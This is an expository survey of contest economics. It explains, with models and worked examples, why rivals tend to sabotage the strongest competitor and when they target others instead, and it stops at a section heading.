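# Why strong contestants attract sabotage and may reduce or hide their effort

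## Contests, sabotage and the three claims to be tested

In economics, a contest is a competition in which several parties spend resources they cannot recover to win a prize, which goes to whoever outperforms the others. Sports, lawsuits, patent races, election campaigns and wars are all examples. Competition for a promotion is another. If three colleagues work long hours in the hope of filling one vacancy, the two who are passed over cannot recover the time they spent.

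An employee competing for a promotion can try to win through productive effort or sabotage. Productive effort is whatever a contestant spends on raising its own output. Sabotage is a deliberate, costly act that lowers a rival's output or chance of winning, done for the saboteur's gain. The labor economist Edward Lazear put sabotage at the center of a model of promotion in 1989. *Sabotage in Contests* (Amegashie, 2013) recounts that Lazear called it "industrial politics", and in an office it can be as mild as keeping useful information from a colleague who should have it. *Sabotage in Contests* (Chowdhury and Gürtler, 2015) collects cruder cases. In the 1890s the owner of the National Cash Register Company employed salesmen whose whole job was to follow rival salesmen from shop to shop and talk customers into canceling their orders. Male satin bowerbirds wreck one another's bowers, the decorated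 structures that females use to judge males.

Sabotage differs from some similar behaviors in that it is done for gain. Spite is harm done for no material benefit. Jeon and Mago (2026), in *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making*, review experiments in which people destroy a stranger's money and gain nothing by it. People punish others for breaking a norm or acting unfairly, usually without expecting to profit. Cheating, such as doping, typically improves the cheater's own performance, although a boxer who puts an irritant on his gloves is both cheating and sabotaging his opponent.

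### What a contestant weighs

Chowdhury and Gürtler write the expected payoff of a contestant, labeled i, in a form general enough to cover most of the models in this field:

payoffᵢ = w₂ + pᵢ(e, s) × Δw − cᵢ(eᵢ, sᵢ)

Here w₂ is what a loser receives and Δw is the extra amount the winner receives. The winning probability pᵢ depends on every contestant's productive effort, e, and sabotage, s. The last term is the cost of contestant i's own effort and sabotage, including the risk of getting caught. If losers receive nothing, the formula reduces to the chance of winning times the prize, minus the cost of effort and sabotage.

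Suppose the promotion is worth 90 to each of the three colleagues, and an afternoon of sabotage costs the saboteur 2. If the sabotage raises their chance of promotion from 33 to 37 percent, the expected gain is 4 percent of 90, or 3.6, so it is worth doing. A contestant who reasons this way adds sabotage until a little more would cost as much as it gains, and chooses how much productive effort to make by the same rule.

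In the formula, sabotage by others lowers pᵢ, which makes the victim poorer. Whether the victim also works less depends on how much another hour of work would add to the chance of winning. For a colleague whose chances have fallen from 50 to 30 percent, the next hour may be worth as much as before, or more. Much of the disagreement between models is about how sabotage changes the value of that extra hour.

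Economists predict behavior by looking for an equilibrium, which is a set of choices, one for each contestant, such that nobody could do better by changing only their own choice. A strong contestant "expects" sabotage in the sense that contestants in an equilibrium correctly foresee one another's conduct.

The favorite is the contestant with the highest chance of winning before sabotage is counted, and the underdog is the one with the lowest. Sabotage is left out because it can erase the difference between them. The favorite's strength can come from ability or from a lead. Ability exists before the contest begins. In many models it means simply that the contestant finds effort less burdensome, and *Sabotage in Asymmetric Contests* (Harbring, Irlenbusch and colleagues, 2004) sets up its favorites and underdogs this way. A lead is an advantage gained during the contest. It can arise between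 people of identical ability, and a less able contestant can also hold it. For example, the ablest of the three colleagues may have had a poor year while a middling one landed the big client.

Leads and talent call for different analysis. A lead can exist only in a multi-round contest, where the contestants see the standings and choose again. It is also partly a matter of choice, since a contestant who fears sabotage can avoid building one. Contestants cannot choose to be less talented, but they can stay out of the contest or hide their talent.

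### Three claims

In 1954 the economist Martin Shubik considered a duel among three people and noticed that the best shooter may not be the most likely to survive, because the other two have reason to fire at the best shooter first. Applying this idea to contests leads to three claims that are easy to confuse.

The targeting claim is that rivals aim their sabotage at the strongest contestant. It applies only to contests with at least three contestants, because with two, each has only one rival to sabotage. The holding-back claim is that the strongest contestant puts less effort into productive work because it expects to be the target. The concealment claim is that the strongest contestant does the work but hides its ability or results from its rivals.

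Targeting can occur without any holding back. Münster (2006), in *Selection Tournaments, Sabotage, and Participation*, models a promotion contest among three or more colleagues who know one another's abilities. Sabotage in the simplest version of this model does additive damage, meaning that it subtracts a fixed amount from the victim's output. Provided the colleagues are not too unequal, all of them sabotage all their rivals, the ablest suffers most, and everyone ends up with the same chance of promotion. Yet each colleague's productive effort x satisfies

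w × g × φ′(x) = k × C′(x)

The left side contains the value of the promotion (w), the amount by which one more unit of output raises the chance of winning it (g), and the output that a little more effort yields (φ′). The right side is the cost of that extra effort, where k is lower for abler people. The sabotage a colleague suffers doesn't appear in the equation because it reduces existing output but not what the next hour of work yields. Because sabotage has leveled everybody's chances, g is the same for all. So the ablest colleague works hardest and suffers the most damage. Such a person may well regret having entered, and Münster shows that the ablest may prefer to stay out, but among those who do compete, the ablest still works hardest.

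Some laboratory evidence supports the reverse case, in which people work less even though no one is singled out as a target. In *Tournaments and Office Politics*, Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2010) paid people to do a real task, either by the piece or by rank, and in some sessions let competitors judge one another's output. Competitors marked each other down, and paying by rank raised effort only when they couldn't do this. Sabotage of this kind can discourage all the competitors, even if no one identifies a front-runner. This supports one part of the holding-back claim, that people who expect sabotage work less, but leaves open whether the strongest cut back more than the rest.

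Unlike contestants who hold back, those who conceal their effort may be working as hard as they can. For example, an employee who wins a large client and tells only the boss has done the work without attracting rivals' attention. This works only if the boss can see the result and the rivals cannot, so it is impossible where there is a public scoreboard. Holding back and concealment are therefore partly substitutes. Contestants who can easily hide their effort have little reason to work less, but if hiding is impossible, working less or not entering may be the only protection left.

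Secrecy does not always mean that a contestant fears sabotage. A contestant may keep quiet to stop others copying a method, and a colleague who withholds information that others need for their own work is sabotaging them. Successful concealment also makes it harder to test whether rivals want to attack the strongest contestant. If they cannot tell who that is, they will spread their attacks around or aim them at the wrong people, so the strongest may escape attack even if everyone wants to attack the strongest.

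Challengers may also leave sabotage to one another, because damage to the favorite helps all of them but only the attacker spends resources on it. For this reason, Konrad (2000), in *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests*, calls sabotage a "small number" phenomenon. This problem affects how much sabotage the challengers supply, which is a separate question from how the favorite responds to the prospect of it.

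### The ordinary discouragement effect

A favorite may also work less for reasons unrelated to sabotage. Economists have long described a "discouragement effect" in unequal contests: the underdog sees little hope of winning and gives up, and the favorite, no longer under pressure, relaxes. Anyone who attributes a strong contestant's reduced effort to fear of sabotage has to rule out this effect first.

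In the textbook model of a contest between two contestants, each one's chance of winning is its ability times its spending, divided by the sum of that product for both. March and Sahm (2016), in *Asymmetric Discouragement in Asymmetric Contests*, show that in equilibrium, if one contestant is η times as able as the other, each spends η/(η + 1)² of the prize. Equally able contestants each spend 25 percent of the prize. If one is twice as able, each spends about 22 percent, and if one is four times as able, each spends 16 percent. Both spend less when their abilities differ because an extra unit of spending raises the underdog's chance of winning by less than it would against an equal, and the favorite can get the same chance of winning for less money.

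March and Sahm then tested this on 192 people in Munich, who spent points on lottery tickets for a prize. In the equal contests, each point bought one ticket. In the unequal ones, one member of each pair got two tickets per point. With a prize of 1,000 points, and after practice rounds, people in equal pairs spent 260 points on average. In unequal pairs, the disadvantaged players spent 191 and the advantaged players 259, so only the disadvantaged cut back. March and Sahm suggest that advantaged players come to expect the prize and would hate to miss it. The advantage was only two to one, however, and another experiment they cite found that both sides cut back when it was four to one.

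The theory is less robust than its popularity suggests. *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests* (Drugov and Ryvkin, 2020) examines the widely used single-round models and finds only one, up to a change of notation, that fully matches the standard account. In one counterexample, ability multiplies a contestant's own effort and shrinks the rival's in proportion. As long as effort is costly enough to keep the underdog from dropping out, the favorite's effort is proportional to τ and the underdog's to 1/τ, where τ is the ratio of the favorite's ability to the underdog's. At a ratio of 1.2, the favorite works 20 percent harder than in an equal contest and the underdog 17 percent less, so their total effort rises slightly.

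In other models, the effect of inequality on total effort depends on how the inequality arises. Suppose that greater ability means a lower cost per unit of effort, and that two equally able contestants exert efforts that add up to half the prize. If one becomes twice as able and the other doesn't change, total effort rises to two thirds of the prize. If instead one becomes 50% more able and the other 50% less able, total effort falls to three eighths of the prize.

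Here too, "effort" can mean either what a contestant spends or the work that spending produces, and anyone who claims that the strongest "works less" has to specify which. The contest in which one side is twice as able and each spends two ninths of the prize is the same as the one in which the total rises to two thirds, but the first description measures spending and the second measures output. The favorite spends two ninths, a little less than the quarter it would spend against an equal. Each unit of its spending now yields two units of work, so its output rises from a quarter to four ninths.

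Field evidence on the effect is also mixed. Drugov and Ryvkin cite studies in which the other competitors performed worse when a superstar was present in golf and chess, but better in sprinting and swimming. They also note that falling behind can discourage a contestant even when the opponents are equally matched, but they doubt that this version of the effect is any more general.

The holding-back claim differs from ordinary discouragement in its cause, which is the fear of sabotage. One way to test it is to compare the same contestants, with the same gap between them, with and without the possibility of sabotage. Ordinary discouragement should appear in both contests, but holding back should appear only when sabotage is possible. Discouragement can also reduce sabotage, because an underdog who has given up on the prize has little reason to sabotage anyone. Harbring and colleagues found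 a hint of this in three-player laboratory contests, where underdogs sabotaged favorites less when they faced two of them than when they faced one. A favorite who is so far ahead that rivals give up may therefore face less sabotage.

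## Why rivals aim at the strongest

### The three-person duel

Game theorists call Shubik's duel among three people a truel. Suppose A hits the target 80 percent of the time, B 70 percent and C 60 percent. All three fire once, at the same moment, each at the better shot of the other two. So A fires at B, while B and C fire at A. A survives only if both miss, which has a probability of 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. B survives if A misses, which has a probability of 0.20. Nobody fires at C, who is certain to survive, so the chance of survival falls as skill rises.

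This example assumes the aiming rule. In a single round where everyone fires at once, a shot cannot protect the person who fires it, because the others have already fired. *Cooperative vs. Non-Cooperative Truels* (Bossert, Brams and Kilgour, 2000) analyzes such a round among shooters who never miss, where the choice of target depends entirely on each shooter's preferences about who else survives. The reason to fire at the most accurate shooter is that the survivors have to face each other afterwards.

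Shubik's own version includes those later rounds. Before each shot, chance picks one of the surviving players to fire, and the shooting continues until one player is left. Ferguson's *Choice of Weapons for the Truel* works through a case where A hits 80 percent of the time, B 60 percent and C 40 percent. Whoever scores the first hit then duels the remaining player. B would win a duel with C 60 percent of the time but one with A only 43 percent of the time, so B fires at A. C would beat B 40 percent of the time and A 33 percent, so C fires at A too. A would rather duel C than B, so A fires at B.

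A scores the first hit with probability 0.8/1.8, or 44 percent, and then beats C two times in three. A therefore wins 29.6 percent of the time, less often than B (33.3 percent) or C (37.0 percent), despite being the best shot.

If the players instead fire in a fixed order, C does even better by shooting into the ground until A or B has been hit. With the same hit rates and A and B equally likely to start, A wins 33 percent of the time, B 19 percent and C 48 percent. C gains from the fight between A and B without contributing to it. Konrad expects little sabotage when there are many contestants because they are tempted to do the same.

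Ferguson also asks what hit rates the players would choose if they picked them one after another before playing Shubik's version. The first picks 50 percent, the second picks 100 percent and the third picks slightly less than 50. Their chances of winning are about 25, 33 and 42 percent. The third player could have chosen to be an almost perfect shot, but does best as the weakest of the three.

The weakest player does not always come out ahead, however. Kilgour's *The simultaneous truel* (1971) found that with repeated simultaneous fire the poorest shot has the best chance of survival "in many cases", and *Truels, or the survival of the weakest* (2006) concludes only that the best shot does not necessarily have the best chance. A large enough advantage in skill outweighs being everyone's target. In Shubik's version, where A, B and C have hit rates of 80, 40 and 20 percent, B and C still fire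 at A, but A wins 46 percent of the time, B 29 percent and C 26 percent.

In some truels, the two best shots mostly leave each other alone. *Survival of the strongest in a sequential truel* describes a game in which these two act before the weakest player, everyone can see who shot at whom, and all three get nothing if each holds fire in turn. In one equilibrium, the two stronger players tacitly cooperate to make the weakest shoot. The weakest sometimes shoots at the middle player, and the strongest survives most often. The game also has the familiar equilibrium in which the two best shots fire at each other.

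Shubik thought the truel applied to elections and to relations between countries, where a weak country may benefit from a conflict between two strong ones. But in a truel, unlike in an ordinary contest, shooting takes no effort or resources, a hit removes the victim altogether, and nobody does any productive work.

### Why damage to the likelier winner is worth more

Münster's promotion model has all these missing elements. Each contestant's output is

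qᵢ = xᵢ − Sᵢ + εᵢ

where xᵢ is what the contestant produces by its own effort, Sᵢ is the total sabotage it receives, and εᵢ is luck, or "noise", which can be good or bad. Everyone's luck comes from the same distribution, and one contestant's luck does not affect another's. The contestants know one another's abilities and choose their effort and sabotage at the same time. Whoever has the highest output wins the whole prize.

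Chowdhury and Gürtler consider an extreme case in which a contestant is sure that one rival will outperform all the others. The contestant only has to beat that rival to win, so sabotaging anyone else is wasted effort. Münster shows that the favorite is still the better target when nobody can be sure which rival will turn out to be the strongest.

Suppose C is competing against A and B, and A is more likely to win than B. Given how lucky C has been, C has a 40 percent chance of beating A and an 80 percent chance of beating B, so the chance of beating both and winning is 0.4 × 0.8 = 32 percent. Now suppose one unit of sabotage would raise C's chance against either rival by 5 percentage points. Using it on A would raise C's chance of winning to 0.45 × 0.8 = 36 percent, while using it on B would raise it only to 0.4 × 0.85 = 34 percent. Sabotaging A helps more because beating one rival is useful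 only if C also beats the other, and C is twice as likely to beat B as to beat A.

But a unit of sabotage may not add the same 5 points against both rivals. How much it adds depends on how often C's output and the rival's are so close that one unit decides who is ahead. If A is usually far in front, a unit of sabotage might raise C's chance against A by only 2 points. That would add 1.6 points to C's overall chance of winning, less than the 2 points C would gain by sabotaging B.

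Münster rules this out by assuming that the noise is log-concave. Let F(z) be the chance of beating a rival when one's lead, including one's own luck, is z, and let f(z) be the rate at which this chance rises as the lead grows. Log-concavity means that the ratio f(z)/F(z) falls as z rises. In other words, the better the chance of beating a rival already is, the smaller the percentage by which another unit of lead improves it. Adding 5 points to C's 80 percent chance against B is an improvement of 6.25 percent. Since C's chance against A is lower, the same unit must improve it by more than 6.25 percent, which is more than 2.5 points. Multiplied by the 80 percent chance of beating B, this adds more than 2 points to C's chance of winning, so A is the better target after all. In symbols,

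f(z_A) × F(z_B) > f(z_B) × F(z_A)

where z_A and z_B are C's leads over A and B, and z_A is the smaller. The left side is the gain from damaging A and the right side is the gain from damaging B. The inequality holds however lucky C is, so it also holds on average.

Most of the distributions that economists commonly use, including the normal bell curve, are log-concave. The assumption can fail when luck occasionally has a very large effect. Suppose A is 5 units ahead of both B and C, and each contestant's luck is usually close to zero but occasionally brings a breakthrough worth 10 units. C then beats A only if C has a breakthrough and A does not, and taking one unit from A would not change that. But taking one unit from B can decide the close race between B and C. C should therefore sabotage B, the weaker rival.

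Münster proves that in every equilibrium, a contestant who sabotages either of two rivals sabotages the one with the higher expected output more. The proof requires that the noise is log-concave, that the two rivals are equally hard to sabotage, and that sabotaging a rival does not get easier the more a contestant does it.

Chowdhury and Gürtler list several other models in which the ablest contestants suffer the most sabotage, including one of negative campaigning in elections. They also note that bowers suffer more destruction when an unusually large number of berries has been artificially added to them. Münster cites psychological studies in which victims of workplace bullying were more achievement-oriented, punctual and conscientious than a control group. Psychologists often explain this by saying that the victims violate group norms by working harder than the group thinks proper. Münster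 suggests that they may be bullied because they are dangerous rivals for promotion.

The argument also depends on there being only one prize. *Selection Efficiency in Multiple-Prize Tournaments with Sabotage* (Huang, Hsueh and Zhao, 2024) studies three-person contests in which second place may also pay. If only first place pays, each contestant does best to sabotage the stronger rival. If first and second place pay the same, then under a similar assumption about luck, each does best to sabotage the weaker rival. Contestants then need only avoid last place, which means beating one rival, and the weaker one is easier to beat.

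### How sabotage evens out the chances

If everyone sabotages the favorite most, the favorite's lead shrinks. Münster shows that the other contestants' sabotage can close the gap between two rivals but cannot reverse it, as long as both are equally easy to damage. In a truel, by contrast, the best shooter can end up with the worst chance of surviving. The results differ because a shot either misses or removes its victim, while contestants in Münster's model can adjust their sabotage by small amounts. Once they have brought the favorite down to the next rival's level, they have no reason to target the favorite more than that rival.

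The gap closes completely under two further assumptions: damage is additive, as in the equation for output above, and the cost of sabotage depends only on its total amount, not on who receives it. Suppose C sabotages both A and B, and A is still likelier to win than B. C could then shift a little sabotage from B to A. The total cost would stay the same, but C's chance of winning would rise, because damage to the likelier winner helps C more. So C's original choice was not the best one available, and the situation was not an equilibrium.

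In equilibrium, therefore, a contestant who sabotages all its rivals leaves them with equal chances of winning. If C sabotages both A and B, then A and B are equally likely to win. If A also sabotages both B and C, then B and C are equally likely to win, so all three have a one in three chance. With more contestants, everyone's chances are still equal if two of them sabotage all their rivals. This happens even if nobody cares about fairness, because each contestant directs its sabotage where an extra unit helps it most.

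Strong contestants can be sabotaged even in a knockout tournament, where each contestant faces only one opponent at a time, because semifinalists also care about whom they will meet in the final. Münster points out that they can gain by sabotaging the stronger player in the other semifinal, or by helping the weaker one. Keeping contestants apart protects the strongest more reliably than a knockout format does, because people who don't know one another well cannot tell which rival is the strongest.

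### A worked example

Suppose that A, B and C compete for a prize of 360. A and B are equally able. Each pays half the square of its productive effort plus half the square of its total sabotage, and C pays double for both. Each unit of productive effort yields one unit of output. The noise has a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that is log-concave and gives a simple formula for the chance of winning:

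chance of i = e^(vᵢ/β) ÷ (e^(v_A/β) + e^(v_B/β) + e^(v_C/β))

Here v is a contestant's output after sabotage but before luck, and β, the scale of the noise, is 20/3, so luck typically moves output by 8 or 9 units in either direction.

If A and B each produced 12 units, C produced 6 and nobody sabotaged anyone, A and B would each win about 42 percent of the time and C 17 percent. With Gumbel noise, the first bit of sabotage raises the saboteur's chance of winning at a rate equal to that chance times the target's chance, divided by β. For A, a unit of sabotage against B would add about 2.6 percentage points, worth about 9 when the prize is 360. A unit against C would add only 1.1 points, worth about 4. So A and B would start by sabotaging each other. As the damage mounts, A's and B's chances fall toward C's, and the advantage of attacking the stronger rival disappears.

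In equilibrium, all three contestants have the same chance of winning. One more unit of productive effort raises that chance by 1/30, which is worth 12. For A and B, the cost of another unit equals the number of units they are already producing, so they stop at 12. Each unit costs C twice as much, so C stops at 6. A unit of sabotage is worth half as much as a unit of productive effort, because it improves the saboteur's position against one rival instead of two. A and B therefore each commit 6 units of sabotage, and C commits 3.

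The contestants produce 30 units in total and destroy 15. The remaining 15 must be divided equally, so each contestant ends up with 5. A and B must lose 7 units each, and C only 1.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productive effort | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| Sabotage dealt | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Sabotage received | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| Expected net output | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Chance of winning | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Chance with the same efforts and no sabotage | 42% | 42% | 17% |

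The model determines how much sabotage each contestant deals and receives, but not exactly who attacks whom. In one equilibrium, A and B each aim 5.5 units at each other and 0.5 at C, while C aims 1.5 at each of them. Other divisions are also equilibria, but in all of them A and B each aim at least 5 of their 6 units at the other. A and B therefore do most of the damage to each other. C commits only a fifth of the sabotage, yet its chance of winning is almost twice what it would be without sabotage. As in the truel, the weakest contestant benefits most from the fight between the other two.

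### How unequal the contestants can be

In this example, C's costs are double those of A and B, yet sabotage makes all three equally likely to win. Sabotage cannot equalize their chances if their abilities differ too much. Münster calculates how large the difference can be in contests with quadratic costs like these, where lower ability raises the costs of effort and sabotage by the same proportion.

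With two able contestants, A and B, and a weaker one, C, all three can have equal chances of winning only if C's costs are at most 2.5 times theirs. At exactly 2.5, C produces 4.8 units and nobody sabotages C. A and B still produce 12 units each, but all 14.4 units of sabotage are aimed at them, which leaves each with 4.8 as well. If C's costs were any higher, the chances would be equal only if A and B helped C, which they have no reason to do. They sabotage only each other, and each remains more likely to win than C.

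With one able contestant and two weaker ones, the limit is only 1.6. At this ratio, A produces 12 units and B and C produce 7.5 each. B and C each aim all 3.75 units of their sabotage at A, which leaves A with 4.5. A splits 6 units of sabotage between B and C, which leaves them with 4.5 each. If their costs were any higher, B and C would have no more sabotage to redirect from each other to A. The limit is lower than in the other case because A has no equally able rival to do most of the damage to it.

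The limit also depends on the number of contestants. If two contestants are able and all the others are equally weak, it falls from 2.5 with three contestants to about 1.6 with ten. Münster concludes that full equality is less likely in large contests, but under the same formulas the limit for a lone favorite rises slightly, from 1.6 with three contestants to almost 2 with ten.

The equal-chances equilibrium may also break down if luck matters too little, because a contestant who cannot gain from a small change in effort might still gain from a large one. The worked example only just meets Münster's condition for ruling this out. Its noise scale is 6.67, and the condition fails if the scale is below about 6.6. Sabotage may also disappear if even the first unit of it is burdensome, especially in a large contest.

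Past the limit, a lone favorite suffers the most sabotage and still wins most often. Suppose that in the worked example B's costs, like C's, are double, which leaves A as the only able contestant. A then produces about 13.5 units, and B and C about 4.9 each. B and C aim all their sabotage at A, who loses about 6.7 units, while each of them loses 3.4. A wins about 52 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent if everyone put in the same effort and nobody committed sabotage, but is still more than twice as likely to win as either B or C.

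## When the strongest is not the main target

In Münster's basic model, a unit of sabotage does the same damage to every rival, only first place wins a prize, and all contestants compete against each other at once. Without these assumptions, most of the sabotage may fall on someone other than the favorite.

### Skill at work and skill at sabotage

Chen (2003), in *Sabotage in Promotion Tournaments*, also finds that abler people attract more attacks, but in this model "abler" has a narrower meaning. Contestant i's output is

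qᵢ = aᵢxᵢ − ψ(Sᵢ) + εᵢ

where aᵢ is skill at productive work, xᵢ is productive effort and εᵢ is luck. Sᵢ is the total attack on i, which counts each attacker's sabotage in proportion to that attacker's skill at it, b. The function ψ converts attack into lost output, and it rises more and more slowly, so each further attack on the same victim does less damage. An hour of sabotage costs a contestant the same as an hour of work.

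In Münster's model, an attack on A does the same damage however many other people have attacked A. In Chen's model, it does less damage if others have already attacked A. If B has spent weeks undermining A, C's next attack might take only 2 units of output from A but 5 from B. Even if C gains twice as much from each unit A loses as from each unit B loses, B is the better target. Münster says this difference in assumptions is why the contestant with the highest expected output doesn't necessarily suffer the most sabotage in Chen's model.

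What attracts attack in Chen's model is skill at work relative to skill at sabotage, a/b. To see why, suppose that A, B and C all work and all sabotage both rivals. Producing one more unit improves A's position as much as taking one unit from B and one from C. In equilibrium both must take A equally long, since otherwise A would do more of the quicker one. This gives

1/ψ′(S_B) + 1/ψ′(S_C) = b_A/a_A

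where ψ′(S_B) is the output that B would lose to one more unit of attack. If A is much better at sabotage than at work, the right side is large, and A stops only when B and C have suffered so much that further attacks do little. A gifted saboteur's rivals therefore suffer heavily, while the saboteur is the one contestant who never faces those attacks.

Suppose that damage grows with the square root of total attack, that B and C are identical, and that A is 10 percent better than they are at work and 21 percent better at sabotage. A is the best worker but suffers about a third less attack than either rival.

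In Münster's model with additive damage, by contrast, the best worker suffers the most sabotage regardless of anyone's skill at sabotage, as long as every contestant sabotages every rival. The two models agree on the main target if everyone is equally good at sabotage. In Münster's model, sabotage can bring the best worker's chances of winning down to everyone else's, while Chen finds that the highest-caliber people may not have the best chance of promotion.

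### Easy victims

Some people lose more than others from the same act of sabotage. New employees, for example, depend on colleagues for information, so they suffer more when colleagues withhold it. Münster shows that if everyone sabotages all their rivals and damage is additive, the contestants who are hardest to damage have the best chances of winning, regardless of their productive ability.

Suppose each unit of C's sabotage takes two units of output from A but only one from B. C will keep attacking A until sabotaging A is no more useful than sabotaging B. At that point, taking one unit of output from A is worth half as much to C as taking one from B. Since damage to a contestant who is more likely to win is worth more, A must now be less likely to win than B.

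The size of the effect can be large. Keep the prize of 360 and the noise from the earlier worked example, but give all three contestants the same low costs, so that they differ only in how easy they are to damage. If A loses two units of output to each unit of sabotage and the others lose one, the equilibrium is:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productive effort | 8.6 | 13.0 | 13.0 |
| Sabotage received | 4.4 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
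| Output lost to sabotage | 8.9 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Chance of winning | 20% | 40% | 40% |

A receives about half as much sabotage as the others, yet loses slightly more output and wins half as often. Under these assumptions, an easy victim always loses more output than a less vulnerable rival who produces the same amount. Here A loses more even though it produces a third less than B and C. Counting acts of sabotage would therefore be a poor way to find out who suffers most.

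Besides the studies of conscientious bullying victims, Münster cites others in which victims tended to be unassertive and bad at handling conflict. They may have been bullied because they were easy targets, but bullying may also have made them unassertive.

### When finishing last is costly

Contestants who fear finishing last have reason to attack a weaker rival. Suppose again that C has a 40 percent chance of beating A and an 80 percent chance of beating B, given C's own luck. C finishes last only by losing to both, which happens with probability 0.6 × 0.2 = 12 percent. If a unit of sabotage adds 5 percentage points to C's chance of beating either rival, sabotaging A cuts the risk of finishing last to 11 percent, while sabotaging B cuts it to 9 percent. Sabotaging A is still the better way to finish first, because it raises C's chance of winning by 4 percentage points, compared with 2 for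 sabotaging B.

Which target is better depends on how the prizes are spaced. C's expected prize is

second prize + (first − second) × chance of finishing first − (second − last) × chance of finishing last

By sabotaging A, C therefore gains 4 percent of the gap between first and second prize, plus 1 percent of the gap between second and last. By sabotaging B, C gains 2 percent of the first gap and 3 percent of the second. In this example, B is the better target when the second gap is larger than the first.

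The switch doesn't always come there, because a unit of sabotage may not add the same 5 points against both rivals. Huang and colleagues show that, under certain conditions on the distribution of luck and on costs, a large enough lower gap produces an equilibrium where each contestant sabotages only the weaker of its two rivals. The two abler contestants attack the weakest, the weakest attacks the middle one, and nobody attacks the ablest. The ablest also works hardest, so it keeps its advantage. Huang and colleagues conclude that an organizer who wants to identify the best person may do better with several prizes than with one.

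Real incentive schemes often combine rewards for the top performers with penalties for the bottom ones. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe a review system at Microsoft that ranked employees against one another, with bonuses and promotions for those at the top and the threat of dismissal for those at the bottom. One engineer reported that people openly sabotaged their colleagues' work. By the argument above, an employee near the bottom who had little hope of a bonus would do best to undermine another struggling colleague.

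### Knockout tournaments

In a knockout tournament, the strongest contestant may be the saboteur. Amegashie and Runkel (2005), in *Sabotaging Potential Rivals*, model a contest with two semifinals and a final. In each match, whoever makes the greater effort wins, and neither player gets back the effort they spent. Before the semifinals, players can spend resources to help the weaker player in the other match. Amegashie and Runkel count this as indirect sabotage because it is meant to eliminate the stronger player.

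Suppose players 1 to 4 value winning the tournament at 40, 30, 20 and 10 respectively. A higher value makes a player stronger in this model because it justifies more effort. In a final, the stronger player can expect to gain the difference between the two players' values, and the weaker player nothing. Player 1 can therefore expect to gain 10 from a final against player 2, but 30 from a final against player 4.

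If player 1 meets player 3 in one semifinal while players 2 and 4 meet in the other, player 1 sabotages player 2, the second-strongest player, by putting 2.5 into helping player 4, who then wins that semifinal about 71 percent of the time. Nobody else sabotages anyone. Player 3 would also gain from facing player 4 in the final, so it fights harder, and player 1 reaches the final only about 85 percent of the time instead of almost always. Even so, player 1's expected payoff rises from 10 to about 14.6.

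The result depends on the draw. If players 1 and 2 meet in a semifinal, nobody sabotages anyone. Players 3 and 4 would gain nothing from a final against either of them. Player 1 could help player 4 beat player 3, but reaching the final would then become more valuable to player 2 by the same amount, and player 2 would fight harder, cancelling out player 1's gain. If player 1 meets player 4 and player 2 meets player 3, there is no equilibrium in which everyone makes a definite choice and either only player 1 sabotages or nobody does.

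Political primaries have a similar structure because each party's nominee goes on to face the other's. Amegashie and Runkel mention that supporters of George W. Bush discussed sabotaging the other party's primary so that it would nominate the worst possible candidate.

In contests with several rounds, the standings rather than the pairings can also give rivals a reason to attack an underdog early.

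### Teams

When teams compete, the best target is the member whose loss would most reduce the team's output, who may not be the strongest member. Gürtler (2005), in *A Note on Sabotage in Collective Tournaments*, considers two teams, each with one more able and one less able member. The more able members work harder, but all the sabotage is aimed at the less able ones.

Gürtler assumes that extra effort by one person yields less and less, and that each member's effort makes the other's more useful. In his example, a team's output is

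√x₁ + √x₂ + k·x₁·x₂

where x₁ and x₂ are the members' efforts after sabotage, and k measures how much they depend on each other. Suppose the stronger member contributes 5 and the weaker one 2, and an opponent can remove one unit from either. Removing it from the stronger member lowers the sum of the square roots by 0.24, and removing it from the weaker member lowers it by 0.41. The product x₁·x₂ falls from 10 to 8 in the first case and to 5 in the second. Attacking the weaker member does more harm on both counts.

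This result depends on damage being additive. If sabotage instead removed a fifth of the victim's effort, the product would fall from 10 to 8 whichever member the opponent attacked. The sum of the square roots would fall by 0.24 if the opponent attacked the stronger member and by 0.15 if it attacked the weaker one, so the stronger member would be the better target. Gürtler also assumes that the two members play interchangeable roles, so the result may not apply to a team that depends on one specialist.

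### Two contestants

With only two contestants, each can sabotage only the other, so the question is which one sabotages more. Strength alone does not determine this. Suppose damage is additive and A has an 80 percent chance of beating B. If one unit of damage to B would raise A's chance to 82 percent, one unit of damage to A would raise B's chance from 20 to about 22 percent. The gains are about equal because both actions change the gap between the contestants by the same amount.

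Much the same is true of multiplicative damage if each contestant's chance of winning equals its share of total output. Suppose A's output is 80 and B's is 20. A raises its chance from 80 to 81.6 percent by destroying a tenth of B's output, while B raises its chance from 20 to 21.7 percent by destroying a tenth of A's. If their outputs were equal, either could gain 2.6 percentage points this way, so sabotage is more useful in a close contest. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Contests with multiplicative sabotage effect*, likewise find that two contestants may sabotage each other more when they are similarly productive, and that the more productive one doesn't necessarily suffer more attacks.

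If both contestants gain equally from sabotage, the one who finds it easier will do more of it. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe a model, developed for a study of German soccer, in which sabotage is easier for the underdog. The abler contestant gets more out of productive effort and so works harder. Effort and sabotage are substitutes, so the underdog, who works less, sabotages more. But Amegashie and Runkel cite a two-player model by Matthias Kräkel with an equilibrium in which only the abler player sabotages. In that model, sabotage takes no effort and the players choose it before they compete.

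Sabotage may even disappear. In Chung's *Target Setting in Contests with Sabotage*, two unequal contestants choose the prize they will receive if they win, and a larger prize makes productive effort harder. Neither sabotages the other in any equilibrium in which their later choices are also optimal.

In a two-person contest, an underdog with little to gain from working may turn to sabotage, and the favorite is the only rival it can attack. Heavier sabotage of the favorite in such a contest is therefore not evidence that contestants target the strongest rival.

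| Condition | Likely target |
|---|---|
| One prize, additive damage, rivals equally easy to damage | The likeliest winner |
| Each further attack on the same victim does less damage | Whoever is best at work relative to sabotage |
| One contestant is easier to damage | Not necessarily the easy victim, which may lose the most output even if rivals attack it less |
| Finishing last costs much more than finishing first gains | The weaker rival |
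| Knockout with the two strongest in separate semifinals | Possibly the second-strongest, with the strongest as saboteur |
| Teams with interchangeable members and additive damage | The weaker member of the other team |
| Two contestants | No choice of target |

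## Whether expected sabotage lowers effort in a single round

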